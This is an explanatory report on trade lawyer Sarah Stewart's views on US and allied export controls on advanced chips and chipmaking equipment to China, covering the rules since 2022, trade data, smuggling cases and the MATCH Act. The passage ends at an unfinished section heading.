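# Sarah Stewart on restricting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China

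## Who is Sarah Stewart, and what do the chip rules restrict?

Sarah Stewart is an American trade lawyer and the chief executive of Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank in Washington. Much of her recent work concerns computer chips and the export controls that the United States imposed on China in October 2022 and tightened in October 2023. Export controls are rules on what companies may sell abroad, to whom, and with what licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The 2022 and 2023 rules mainly restrict the advanced chips that train and run AI models and the machines that factories need to make such chips.

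Stewart supports the restrictions and wants more of them, chiefly on chipmaking equipment. She has written and testified at length about that equipment and about older generations of chips, but has said little publicly about AI chips or smuggling.

### From steel cases to chips

Stewart began her career at the Law Offices of Stewart and Stewart, where she spent more than five years representing US manufacturers and workers in trade cases, with a focus on steel. According to her staff profile, Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Sarah Stewart*, she then worked at a large non-profit and, from 2013 to 2018, at the Office of the United States Trade Representative, the agency that negotiates US trade agreements. There she led the talks on the environment chapter of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement. Her work on export controls came later, at Amazon, where she ran public policy on US trade and export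 control matters until she joined Silverado.

Stewart's years of work on steel show in *Dominance by Design* (2025), her testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China. She treats China's rise in steel and aluminium as the pattern for what it is now doing in chips. She approaches the subject as a trade lawyer concerned with subsidies, prices and market share, and only partly as a specialist in military technology.

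Dmitri Alperovitch and Maureen Hinman launched Silverado Policy Accelerator in February 2021. It is a non-profit that describes itself as bipartisan. It publishes trade data and reports, files comments with government agencies and holds conferences. Alperovitch, its executive chairman, also writes and speaks about chips, but Stewart does not necessarily share his views. Silverado mentions partnerships with industry in its public description of itself but lists no funders there, so readers cannot tell from it whether any chip or equipment company pays for the work.

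### How a factory makes a chip

A chip starts as a thin wafer of silicon or a similar material. The factory, or "fab", coats the wafer, shines ultraviolet light on it to transfer a pattern, and etches the pattern to form tiny switches called transistors. It then wires the transistors into circuits, slices the wafer into chips, and tests and packages them. The process can take two months and thousands of steps, and a single machine can cost more than $100 million, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2023).

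The industry sorts chips by the generation of the process that made them, labelled in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same space. Advanced chips come from the newest processes. Stewart calls chips made at 28 nanometres or larger "foundational"; others call them mature or legacy chips. They go into cars, medical devices, home appliances and missile guidance, and Silverado expected them to account for 76 percent of the world's contract chipmaking capacity in 2024. Nearly every product that contains an advanced chip also needs foundational ones, which is why Stewart objects that US and allied export controls largely do not cover foundational chips.

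Chipmaking equipment matters as much as chips because a country that cannot buy advanced chips may try to make them. Few countries build this equipment. By Stewart's figures, US firms took 47 percent of the world's revenue from chipmaking equipment in 2022, Japanese firms 26 percent and EU firms 18 percent. She cautions in a footnote that these shares are based on where firms are headquartered. US plants in the main census category for such machinery produced only $13.8 billion worth that year, against world revenue of $108 billion, so the United States physically makes less than 47 percent of the equipment.

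The leading US toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Japan has Tokyo Electron, and the Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines for lithography, the light-exposure step. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China has not been able to buy them. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can still produce quite advanced chips if the factory exposes the same layer several times, a technique called multipatterning. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has used multipatterning to make 7-nanometre chips, including AI chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei.

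### The rules of October 2022

Until 2022 the United States mostly restricted Chinese companies one at a time. It put companies such as Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign parties that suppliers need a licence to sell to. The rules of October 7, 2022 applied to all of China. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had explained the change a few weeks earlier. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

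The rules had five main parts. The first required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to anyone in China. The second required one for controlled chips and related technology if the seller knew that they would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The third barred US firms from knowingly supplying almost anything to a Chinese plant making advanced chips, which for processors meant roughly 16 nanometres and below. The fourth covered chipmaking equipment. The fifth barred US citizens and companies from supporting the production of such chips in China without a licence, including by servicing machines. American executives and engineers left jobs in the Chinese industry within weeks.

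These are legally licence requirements, but in practice they work as bans for the most sensitive items, because BIS presumes it will refuse a licence. From the start, there were exceptions for TSMC of Taiwan and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, which received one-year permissions to keep supplying their plants in China.

The equipment rules have two tiers, and most later arguments about them involve this design. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the tiers. Tools that are useful only for advanced chips fall under a country-wide control, so any buyer in China needs a licence to get them. A much larger group of tools works for both old and new generations of chips, and restrictions on these depend on who the buyer is and what it will make. The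 second tier is much harder to enforce because the seller has to know its customer's business, whereas the first only requires the seller to check the machine.

### How US rules reach goods made abroad

Ordinary export controls cover goods that leave the United States and foreign goods with enough American content, usually 25 percent of their value. The foreign direct product rule extends controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if they have no American content.

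The standard example is the chips TSMC made for Huawei in Taiwan, from Huawei's own designs. TSMC's factories relied heavily on American machines, and in 2020 the first Trump administration used that reliance to stop TSMC from making the chips. The October 2022 rules applied the same logic to advanced chips and supercomputers bound for China, and to 28 named Chinese organisations.

A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could in principle build a machine without controlled US technology and sell it to China, because US rules would not cover it. American toolmakers would then lose the sale, and China would still get the machine. The US government therefore needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own rules.

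### What changed in 2023 and 2024

The first problem with the chip controls was that the 2022 rule covered an AI chip only if it met two thresholds at once. The chip had to score at least 4,800 for computing performance, calculated by multiplying its operations per second (in trillions) by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips that it could legally sell in China. They kept the computing power but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second for the A800.

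In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the test, so a computing performance of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. It also added a second measure, performance relative to the chip's area, to cover smaller but powerful chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the threshold change as closing a gap. BIS also extended the chip controls to overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and added detail to the equipment rules. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits.

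The equipment rules developed alongside those of the allies:

- December 2022: news outlets report that the Netherlands and Japan have agreed to adopt controls of their own.
- July 2023: Japan starts requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.
- September 2023: the Netherlands starts requiring licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines and some other tools. Neither government's rules name China.
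- October 2023: the United States revises its own equipment controls together with the chip thresholds.
- December 2, 2024: the United States issues its largest update since 2022.

The December 2024 update put a country-wide control on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, and on more of the equipment for making it. It added tools to the second tier, partly to make multipatterning harder, and 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also greatly expanded the foreign direct product rule, so that a foreign-made tool on the controlled lists can now fall under US rules if it contains even one chip made with US equipment. CSIS points out that every chipmaking tool could contain such a chip.

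BIS exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls. ASML can export from the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron from Japan, under their own governments' rules, but neither can avoid those rules by shipping from a plant in a country without them. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel did not get the exemption. The expanded US controls also clearly cover US toolmakers that had moved production abroad to keep serving Chinese customers.

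### Which equipment rules apply in December 2026

The two-tier structure is still in force. A seller needs a licence to send tools for making advanced chips to anyone in China. It also needs one for general-purpose tools if the buyer is a listed company or plant, or if the seller knows that the plant makes advanced chips. Unlisted Chinese factories that make only foundational chips can still buy most of what they need.

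BIS has since removed three facilities in China from a programme that let them import controlled goods without individual licences, effective at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters telling Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA to halt shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. The letters covered two plants that officials suspected of involvement in making advanced chips, according to Reuters reporting summarised in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026). Such letters bind the companies that receive them, even if no new rule is published.

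The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule during trade talks with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. The MATCH Act, a bill of April 2026 that would ban key equipment sales to China and press allies to do the same, has not become law. Lawmakers were still trying in early December to add it to the annual defence bill, according to the Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

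The administration loosened the chip rules in January 2026, replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some advanced chips. BIS then tightened them on November 19, when it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The November rule also covers chip design and contract manufacturing, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains, but its main changes do not affect the equipment controls.

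### Where Stewart has stated her views

Five items make up the core of her record on these rules. Only the testimony is a full statement under her name alone.

- October 2022, podcast. In Geopolitics Decanted's *How America Pulled the Plug on China's Chips Sector*, Stewart and Alperovitch interview Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, about the new rules. The episode's written summary, which calls the measures "crippling" for Chinese chip companies, is Silverado's text.
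- October 2023, report. *Foundational Fabs* is a Silverado study of how state support built up China's chip industry. Stewart is the last of its five authors, after Andrew David, Haley Ryan, Mihir Torsekar and Yumi Gambrill.
- September and October 2024, import and trade studies. Stewart wrote the September analysis of China's equipment imports with David, who heads Silverado's research. The October study of world chip trade is by Paige Graham and David, without her.
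- June 5, 2025, written testimony. *Dominance by Design*, for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, deals mainly with foundational chips and turns to equipment controls along the way.
- April 2026, press interview. NBC News quoted her on equipment controls and the allies in an article about the MATCH Act. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Silverado In-the-News* reproduces her remarks alongside the organisation's own commentary.

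## What gaps and workarounds does she see?

Stewart's main complaint is that the rules let Chinese makers of foundational chips buy most of their equipment. In her June 2025 testimony, she compared this policy to stopping China from making carbon fibre while letting it corner the world market for aluminium, a comparison she credits to Alperovitch. She had made the same complaint to US trade officials that March. According to Silverado Policy Accelerator's summary of that testimony, she argued that China was "doubling down" on foundational chips while the United States and its allies were controlling advanced technology.

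Her work on workarounds is thinner and consists mostly of trade figures showing where China's equipment comes from.

### The overcapacity argument

Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Foundational Fabs* and Stewart's testimony both begin their argument with state money. China's national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, put more than $50 billion into chip companies in its first two rounds and has another $47 billion for a third. Provincial funds have invested about $45 billion more. Chip companies also get cheap land and tax breaks. By Stewart's figures, government bodies own more than 80 percent of CXMT and more than 90 percent of YMTC, both memory makers. The industrial plan Made in China 2025 set a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. She argues that a company with state backing and a market-share target can keep building factories when a private rival would have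 to stop.

In her account, the result is more capacity than the world needs. She cites an industry forecast that China would have 30 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity by the end of 2025, compared with 17 percent for Taiwan. She also expects China to install three times as much new capacity between 2024 and 2027 as any other country. By her figures, the supply of 22- and 28-nanometre chips in 2027 would exceed demand by 230 percent. Taken literally, this means factories could make more than three times as many of these chips as customers want.

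That is a single forecast for one class of chip, and Stewart concedes that further data on overcapacity are hard to get. She therefore also relies on China's published targets and the precedent of steel and aluminium. *Thin Ice*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, describes growing concern that the new factories will run well below capacity and start price wars to win orders. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also warned of a "coming production surge" in *Chained to China* (2025), but this is not independent confirmation, because the commission had heard Stewart's testimony.

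The next step is low prices, where more of the claims can be tested. *Foundational Fabs* found Chinese prices more than 30 percent below competitors' for some products. The testimony puts the gap at 20 to more than 30 percent for some products in 2022 and 2023. Stewart adds more recent examples. One source put CXMT's memory chips at 20 to 30 percent below the leading producers' prices, and in May 2024 one Chinese company was selling microcontrollers, the small processors that run appliances and car parts, at a quarter of its competitors' price.

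The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found a much smaller price gap when it surveyed US companies in 2024. According to its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, 72 percent of the wafers with comparable prices were cheaper at Chinese foundries (contract chipmakers), and the median Chinese price was 10 percent lower.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different prices. BIS compared what foundries charge for processed wafers, while Silverado compared what chip companies charge for finished chips. Silverado's figure also covers only "some products", while the BIS median describes the middle of a sample. A 10 percent saving on wafers could account for only part of a 30 percent gap in chip prices. The rest would have to come from other sources, such as subsidies to the designers or thinner profit margins. The 30 percent figure therefore shows how far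 Chinese companies undercut rivals in certain markets, but it is a poor guide to the usual gap. Neither figure shows how much of the difference comes from subsidies. Stewart notes that Chinese firms also gain market share because customers in China choose local suppliers.

Her best-documented case of a rival losing market share is Wolfspeed, an American maker of silicon carbide, a material for chips that handle high power. Wolfspeed's share of the silicon carbide wafer market fell from 53 percent in 2022 to 34 percent in 2024, when two Chinese firms had 17 percent each. Chinese suppliers offered six-inch wafers for as little as $500, compared with the $1,500 Wolfspeed had charged two years earlier. A news report that Stewart cites attributed Wolfspeed's approaching bankruptcy to weak demand as well as Chinese pricing. Silicon carbide is also a separate market from the ordinary silicon chips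 that make up most foundational production, so the case is an example of the pattern she fears but doesn't show that it has already happened in ordinary silicon.

The BIS survey offers some support closer to the main market. US suppliers said no other foundry was available for 31 percent of the chips that Chinese foundries made for them. Some had looked outside China and found no foundry willing to take the work.

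### How dependent is the United States on Chinese chips?

Stewart then argues that the United States will come to depend on Chinese chips, including in weapons. Direct imports came to only $2.1 billion in 2024, or 5 percent of US chip imports by value, though they made up 34 percent by number because many were cheap parts such as diodes. She argues that most of the Chinese chips entering the country are hidden inside finished goods.

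The BIS survey gives the best view of that flow. It covered 97 companies that put chips in their products, with combined annual revenue of nearly $3 trillion. Products accounting for 66 percent of their sales contained, or probably contained, at least one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. BIS expected the same of most products that go into the US defence industry. But chips from these foundries made up only about 2.8 percent of the chips in the companies' products, and 1.3 percent by value. The average car in the survey had more than 1,700 chips, of which fewer than 3 percent came from these foundries.

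Most products contain Chinese chips, but these make up a small share of the chips in each product. That weakens any claim that China already dominates US supply. It doesn't remove Stewart's concern, though, because one missing chip can hold up a whole car or missile if the manufacturer can't get it elsewhere. Suppliers were also using foundries outside China for 41 percent of the chips they ordered from Chinese foundries.

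Companies also often do not know who made the chips they buy. In the survey, 44 percent could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries; Stewart rounds this up to half in her testimony. American or European companies had designed nearly all the Chinese-made chips that BIS identified and hired Chinese foundries to produce them, so a buyer who sees a Western brand on a chip may not know where it was made.

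Stewart expects China to use this dependence as leverage. She notes that in December 2024 China responded to new American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are metals used in chipmaking. If China also dominated foundational chips, it could threaten to withhold them whenever Washington tightened controls on advanced ones. She therefore sees the gap on foundational chips as a risk to the existing AI chip rules too.

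The last step is from foundational chips to advanced ones. Stewart makes a commercial argument that companies that dominate cheap chips can go on to compete in more valuable ones, as she says China has done in other industries. There is also a technical argument that a factory could buy general-purpose tools for foundational production, then use them to make more advanced chips or pass them to another factory that does. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, makes the technical argument in much more detail than Stewart does.

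### Record imports of chipmaking equipment

If China is building far more factories than it needs, its equipment purchases should show it. David and Stewart (2024), in *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, added up customs records in six trade categories that consist mainly of chipmaking equipment. The categories include machines for making solar panels and leave out some chip tools. They do not separate tools for foundational chips from tools for advanced ones, so the totals alone cannot show what the machines are for.

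China imported $42.5 billion worth of this equipment in 2023, a record, and almost $15 billion more than Taiwan, the next largest importer. Imports were lower in the first half of 2023 than in the first half of 2022, then rose sharply in the second half. Lithography machines accounted for most of the growth, and the increase from the Netherlands was especially large. The Dutch licence rules took effect that September, so the timing fits a rush to buy before supplies tightened. But imports from Japan, Singapore and the United States also rose in the second half, and customs records do not include buyers' reasons.

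China's imports of chipmaking equipment have kept growing. Graham and David put them at $49.2 billion for 2024 in Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025). They call this a 17 percent rise, which implies a 2023 figure slightly below the original $42.5 billion, perhaps because the data were later revised. Imports rose another 4 percent to $51.1 billion in 2025, according to Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). Stewart is not a named author of either update, though she used the 2024 figure in her testimony.

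Chinese toolmakers are growing too, from a smaller base. The 19 listed companies that Silverado tracks had revenue of $9.1 billion in 2024, up from $3.2 billion in 2021.

### Re-exports through Singapore and Hong Kong

Exporting and importing countries each keep their own record of the trade between them. For 2023, the two records differ widely for some of China's suppliers.

| Supplier | Exports to China, as the supplier reported them | Imports, as China reported them |
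|---|---|---|
| Japan | $11.1 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Singapore | $9.0 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Malaysia | $0.7 billion | $2.0 billion |
| All countries | $42.3 billion | $42.5 billion |

Singapore reported exporting about $2.1 billion more to China than China reported importing from Singapore. David and Stewart infer that some of these exports were probably re-exports, and they conclude the same about Hong Kong. Re-exports create such a gap because China records imports by where the goods were made. If an American company ships a machine to a warehouse in Singapore and then on to a factory in Shanghai, Singapore counts an export to China, but China counts an import from the United States.

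Malaysia's figures differ in the opposite direction, as one would expect if some Malaysian-made machines reached China through another country. The world totals differ by only $0.2 billion, so most of the differences between countries cancel out.

None of this is evidence of smuggling. A smuggler would hide that the goods were going to China, but these exporters declared China as the destination. Re-exporting is lawful if the seller has any licence it needs, and most of this equipment needed none. The mismatch does show that the country a machine ships from can be a poor guide to who made it, which is a problem for any rule that depends on tracing shipments.

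### Why is the US share falling?

The same problem affects Silverado's finding that the US share of China's equipment imports fell from 23 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2025. In the March 2024 study, the US share was already down to about 14 percent ($5.9 billion) in 2023, so much of the fall came before the controls had been in force for long.

One explanation is backfilling, in which Japanese or Dutch companies take orders that US rules stop American companies from filling. Stewart warns that controlling only American tools for foundational chips would give the market to these competitors. The House Select Committee on the CCP found evidence that backfilling has already happened. As Washington tightened its rules for American toolmakers, foreign toolmakers substantially increased their revenue from Chinese companies on US restricted lists.

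The other explanation is that American companies now make more of their machines in Asia. A machine that a US company builds in Malaysia counts as Malaysian in China's import figures. The product data fit this. In 2023 Singapore was China's largest source of machines for chemical vapour deposition, which lays thin films on wafers, and Malaysia was one of its two largest sources of plasma etching machines. Lam Research specialises in both deposition and etching. The three big US toolmakers had clearly not left the Chinese market, since the committee found that each more than doubled the share of its worldwide revenue from Chinese state-owned companies between 2022 and 2024.

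Both are probably happening, and customs data cannot show how much each contributes. The falling US share is therefore weak evidence that American companies have lost business to foreign competitors.

### What the Select Committee found

The committee avoided this problem by getting sales figures directly from Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together have an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world market. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in fiscal 2024, up 66 percent from fiscal 2022 and equal to 39 percent of the five companies' worldwide revenue. The committee's figure is not directly comparable with Silverado's $49.2 billion for the same year because it includes services as well as machines, follows each company's own financial year and leaves out smaller suppliers.

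The committee also described a workaround that Stewart does not discuss in her testimony. When the United States restricts a Chinese company, related companies that are not yet on a list can buy instead. Three such firms, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. The US government did not list them until December 2024, although the committee had publicly linked them to Huawei that October. The committee suspects that Lam moved some sales from restricted companies to newer substitutes between 2023 and 2024.

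The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law, and it did not investigate whether any had. That makes its findings useful for Stewart's case, because the sales it describes were possible under the rules as written. She and the committee define foundational chips differently, though. The committee applies the term to processors above 16 or 14 nanometres and up to 40, and calls anything older "legacy", while Stewart includes everything from 28 nanometres upward.

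### AI chip smuggling

In her testimony, Stewart says that access to the most advanced AI chips will probably shape world politics, but she does not discuss how China gets them illegally. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Portfolio*, a list of the organisation's chip work, contains nothing on AI chip smuggling. The closest items are about Russia: a January 2023 report on its changing import sources, with a case study of its chip suppliers, and a July 2024 data dashboard.

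Stewart came closest to the subject in a February 2022 interview with Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, eight months before the AI chip rules. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *2022 Export Enforcement Priorities* (2022) is a machine-made transcript of that interview. Stewart mostly asked questions, including one about end-use checks, in which US officials visit a buyer to confirm that the goods arrived and are being used for their stated purpose. As she understood it, China did not allow such checks without government notice and approval, which she suggested could defeat the point of the checks.

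Axelrod replied that BIS had two officers in China but that the Chinese government had stopped scheduling visits as it had before. BIS had therefore put 33 Chinese companies on a list that requires exporters to take extra care. He also described a case in which the paperwork for a shipment of night-vision cameras listed a NATO country as the next destination after Hong Kong, but when officials checked, the Hong Kong company had never heard of the deal. BIS believed the cameras were headed for mainland China.

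He had brought a graphics processor, the kind of chip that now trains AI models. He said the same chip can run a child's games console or a surveillance system, so BIS has to find out who will use it. He had 170 people to do this. The year before, the United States had made 32 million exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

Much more evidence on AI chips has appeared since then. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged that smuggling was still fairly limited but would grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, thinks this prediction came true, citing 2024 newspaper investigations that found widespread evidence of banned chips entering China. It also points out that tighter rules make smuggling more profitable, as they did after October 2023.

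Prosecutors have since brought much larger cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). In March 2026 it charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China, as Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) described a separate case that May as one of a growing list. These cases include only what investigators have found, so the full scale of the problem could be larger. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, worried that the smuggling it catches is "just the tip of the iceberg", as quoted by the Office of Senator Cotton.

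By late 2026, the argument in Washington was about how firmly to respond. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused the government of knowingly protecting loopholes for China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, described two options, bargaining with China over the controls or enforcing them strictly, and predicted something in between.

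The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make enforcement stricter. Companies could export advanced chips only if the chips had a way of verifying their location, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted.

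## How would she tighten controls on chipmaking tools and parts?

Stewart wants the United States to restrict more of the equipment that Chinese factories use to make foundational chips, and the parts that keep it running. She wants the Netherlands and Japan to do the same and would offer them something in return. Since 2025 she has also supported a way to force Dutch and Japanese companies to comply if their governments refuse. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would do some of this, but it mainly targets advanced chips.

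### From subsidies to equipment

In February 2022, Congress was preparing to give the chip industry $52 billion under the CHIPS Act. The draft laws kept the money from foreign adversaries and said in general terms that it should serve US economic and security interests. Stewart and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued in an essay for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that Congress should go further. In a passage quoted by Silverado Policy Accelerator, they called for "stronger policy direction" so that the money would transform the chip supply chain. One of Stewart's 2025 proposals would also attach conditions to public support.

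In October 2023, *Foundational Fabs* called for the United States and its partners to agree to control exports of lower-level chipmaking equipment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Think Tank Calls for Multilateral Export Controls Over Low-Level Chip Tools*. To win the partners over, the United States would offer to work with their chip companies on projects in America and elsewhere, some with CHIPS Act incentives. Governments would also help equipment exporters find new markets. The report stressed that the restrictions could not be unilateral.

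Under this offer, chip companies would get the projects, while toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose Chinese orders. The toolmakers would also sell to new factories elsewhere, but those sales might not make up for the lost Chinese ones.

### The three options in her 2025 testimony

In June 2025, Stewart offered three ways to slow the growth of China's foundational chip industry.

Under one of Stewart's proposals, the administration could use its existing powers to control more chipmaking equipment, especially for foundational chips, and any tools, parts or components used to maintain and operate it. The administration should make "every effort" to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to join, using incentives such as lower US tariffs on some of their exports. If they still refused, it could consider using the foreign direct product rule to block their companies' sales to China.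 Stewart does not say which tools she would control, how much tariff relief she would offer or how long she would wait before using the rule.

Another option is to let the Commerce Department temporarily block exports of US equipment or technology to China in "extraordinary circumstances". Congress would have to create this power. The department could use it in any sector covered by Made in China 2025 if China was importing the goods to dominate part of a supply chain and was likely to use that dominance against the United States. The power would extend to goods that the government does not normally control because they are widely available.

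This power would depend on why China was buying, whereas the chip rules depend mostly on what a machine can do or who is buying it. Officials would have to infer China's motive from import patterns and industrial plans, and Stewart does not say how much evidence they would need. Widely available goods are the easiest to buy from someone else, so she says this option would require allied cooperation too.

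Her last option would require equipment companies that receive federal funding or use a tax credit to put US and allied customers ahead of Chinese ones. This could matter during a shortage, when a toolmaker has to choose whose order to fill first, but would change little otherwise. It wouldn't affect foreign toolmakers unless they took US funding or used the credit.

### Why parts and servicing matter

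A ban on new machines would leave China with the ones it already has. ASML alone has sold it hundreds of DUV lithography machines in recent years, according to an April 2, 2026 NBC News article reposted by the blogger intuitivefred888 (2026) as *Bill to ban sale of key AI chipmaking equipment to China introduced*. Chipmaking equipment needs frequent maintenance, and Stewart argues that controls on parts, components and technology would make it harder for China to maintain or upgrade its machines. She acknowledges that China has arguably imported a great deal already, so she expects new controls to delay its expansion rather than stop it.

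American companies cannot service machines in restricted Chinese plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still do. Michelle Nie of CNAS told NBC News that servicing is "a major way China gets around the global export control regime". Some Chinese factories have also upgraded their DUV machines to perform almost as well as EUV machines. The MATCH Act therefore defines servicing to include repairs and also remote help, software updates, training and process adjustments, which could help a factory make better chips without any new hardware.

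Foreign parts can also help China's own toolmakers, which can build machines around components they cannot yet make. The revised MATCH Act would require officials to consider controls on several such components, including electrostatic chucks (which hold the wafer in place), deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers and certain radio-frequency power generators. The bill would also restrict supplies to Chinese toolmakers' plants. Stewart's equipment options focus on parts used to keep chip factories running.

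### How the MATCH Act would work

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill with bipartisan support on April 2, 2026. It would require officials to list "chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in large volumes at a quality comparable to the market leader's, and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips. The United States would then ask allied governments to ban sales of the listed equipment to China and to restrict almost all supplies to the listed plants. If an ally had not done so by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to that country's equipment.

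The department could do this by claiming authority over the machines, since the bill covers foreign goods that contain any controlled American content or a single chip made with American equipment. It could also restrict the American components that go into the machines, so a foreign toolmaker that sold to China could lose parts it needs. Once an ally adopted matching rules, the United States could lift its controls on that ally's exports.

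The bill would exempt existing plants in China owned by companies based elsewhere, such as TSMC and Samsung, as long as the plants stay foreign-owned.

Baumgartner softened the bill before the committee vote. The table compares Stewart's first option with the original text, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and the revised version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

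| | Stewart's first option, June 2025 | Original bill | Revised bill, April 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Equipment for foundational chips | Chokepoint tools and plants making advanced chips | Same |
| Incentive for allies | Lower US tariffs on some exports | None set; officials assess options | None set; officials assess options |
| Deadline for allies | None | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
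| If allies refuse | Administration could consider compulsion | Administration must extend US controls | Administration must extend US controls |
| Equipment licences | Not specified | Refuse | Presume refusal |
| Servicing | Control the tools and parts used for maintenance | Require a licence and refuse it | Require a licence |
| Expiry | None | Five years | Five years |

With the full extension, the revised bill would give allies 300 days instead of 240. That leaves more time for diplomacy, but also for China to stockpile machines and parts. The surge in lithography imports in 2023 suggests stockpiling is a realistic risk.

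The revised bill also dropped the country-wide ban on cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make them, as Reuters reported in *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* calls this change somewhat cosmetic, because controls already kept Chinese chipmakers from buying the tools. A more important change is that the bill no longer names Huawei and Hua Hong, although their plants could still qualify if they make advanced chips. The bill still restricts foreign sales to CXMT, YMTC and SMIC plants that cannot legally buy American tools.

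Under a new clause, nothing in the bill requires the United States to adopt controls that its allies do not match in practice. This addresses Stewart's concern that foreign toolmakers would fill the orders that American companies can no longer take.

The bill's effect on foundational chips is less clear. The original text named all immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The ban would apply to these tools for both advanced and legacy chips, according to the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). The revised text uses control-list categories instead of naming the machines, but 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reported in November that ASML's sales of them were still at risk.

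Chipmakers use immersion machines for 28-nanometre chips, so banning them would slow expansion in a part of the market where Stewart predicts a surplus. Factories making older chips can manage without immersion machines and could probably still buy many of their tools. The bill therefore covers less of the foundational chip industry than she proposed covering in 2025.

### What she said about the bill

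Stewart's comments to NBC emphasized advanced chips more than her testimony had. NBC News paraphrased her as arguing that DUV machines could let China make up for its lower-quality chips by producing more of them, giving it the same total computing power. She said that letting China expand production "just behind the cutting edge" would do as much of a disservice as giving it the most advanced manufacturing technology.

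She said the United States must "always prioritize" moving forward with its allies as cooperatively as possible. If that failed, it would need "backstopping tools". She hoped it would use these only as "a last resort", but said "they need to exist". In its summary of the interview, Silverado Policy Accelerator added that the United States needs to give its partners incentives to act.

These remarks support the bill's basic approach but are not a formal endorsement. She did not comment on the deadline or on making compulsion mandatory, where the bill differs most from her 2025 proposal. Dmitri Alperovitch, Silverado's chairman, endorsed the bill in a statement that Baumgartner's office published, saying it would help "hold our allies' feet to the fire". His wording is harsher than Stewart's, and the statement is in his name alone.

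### Has her view on acting without allies changed?

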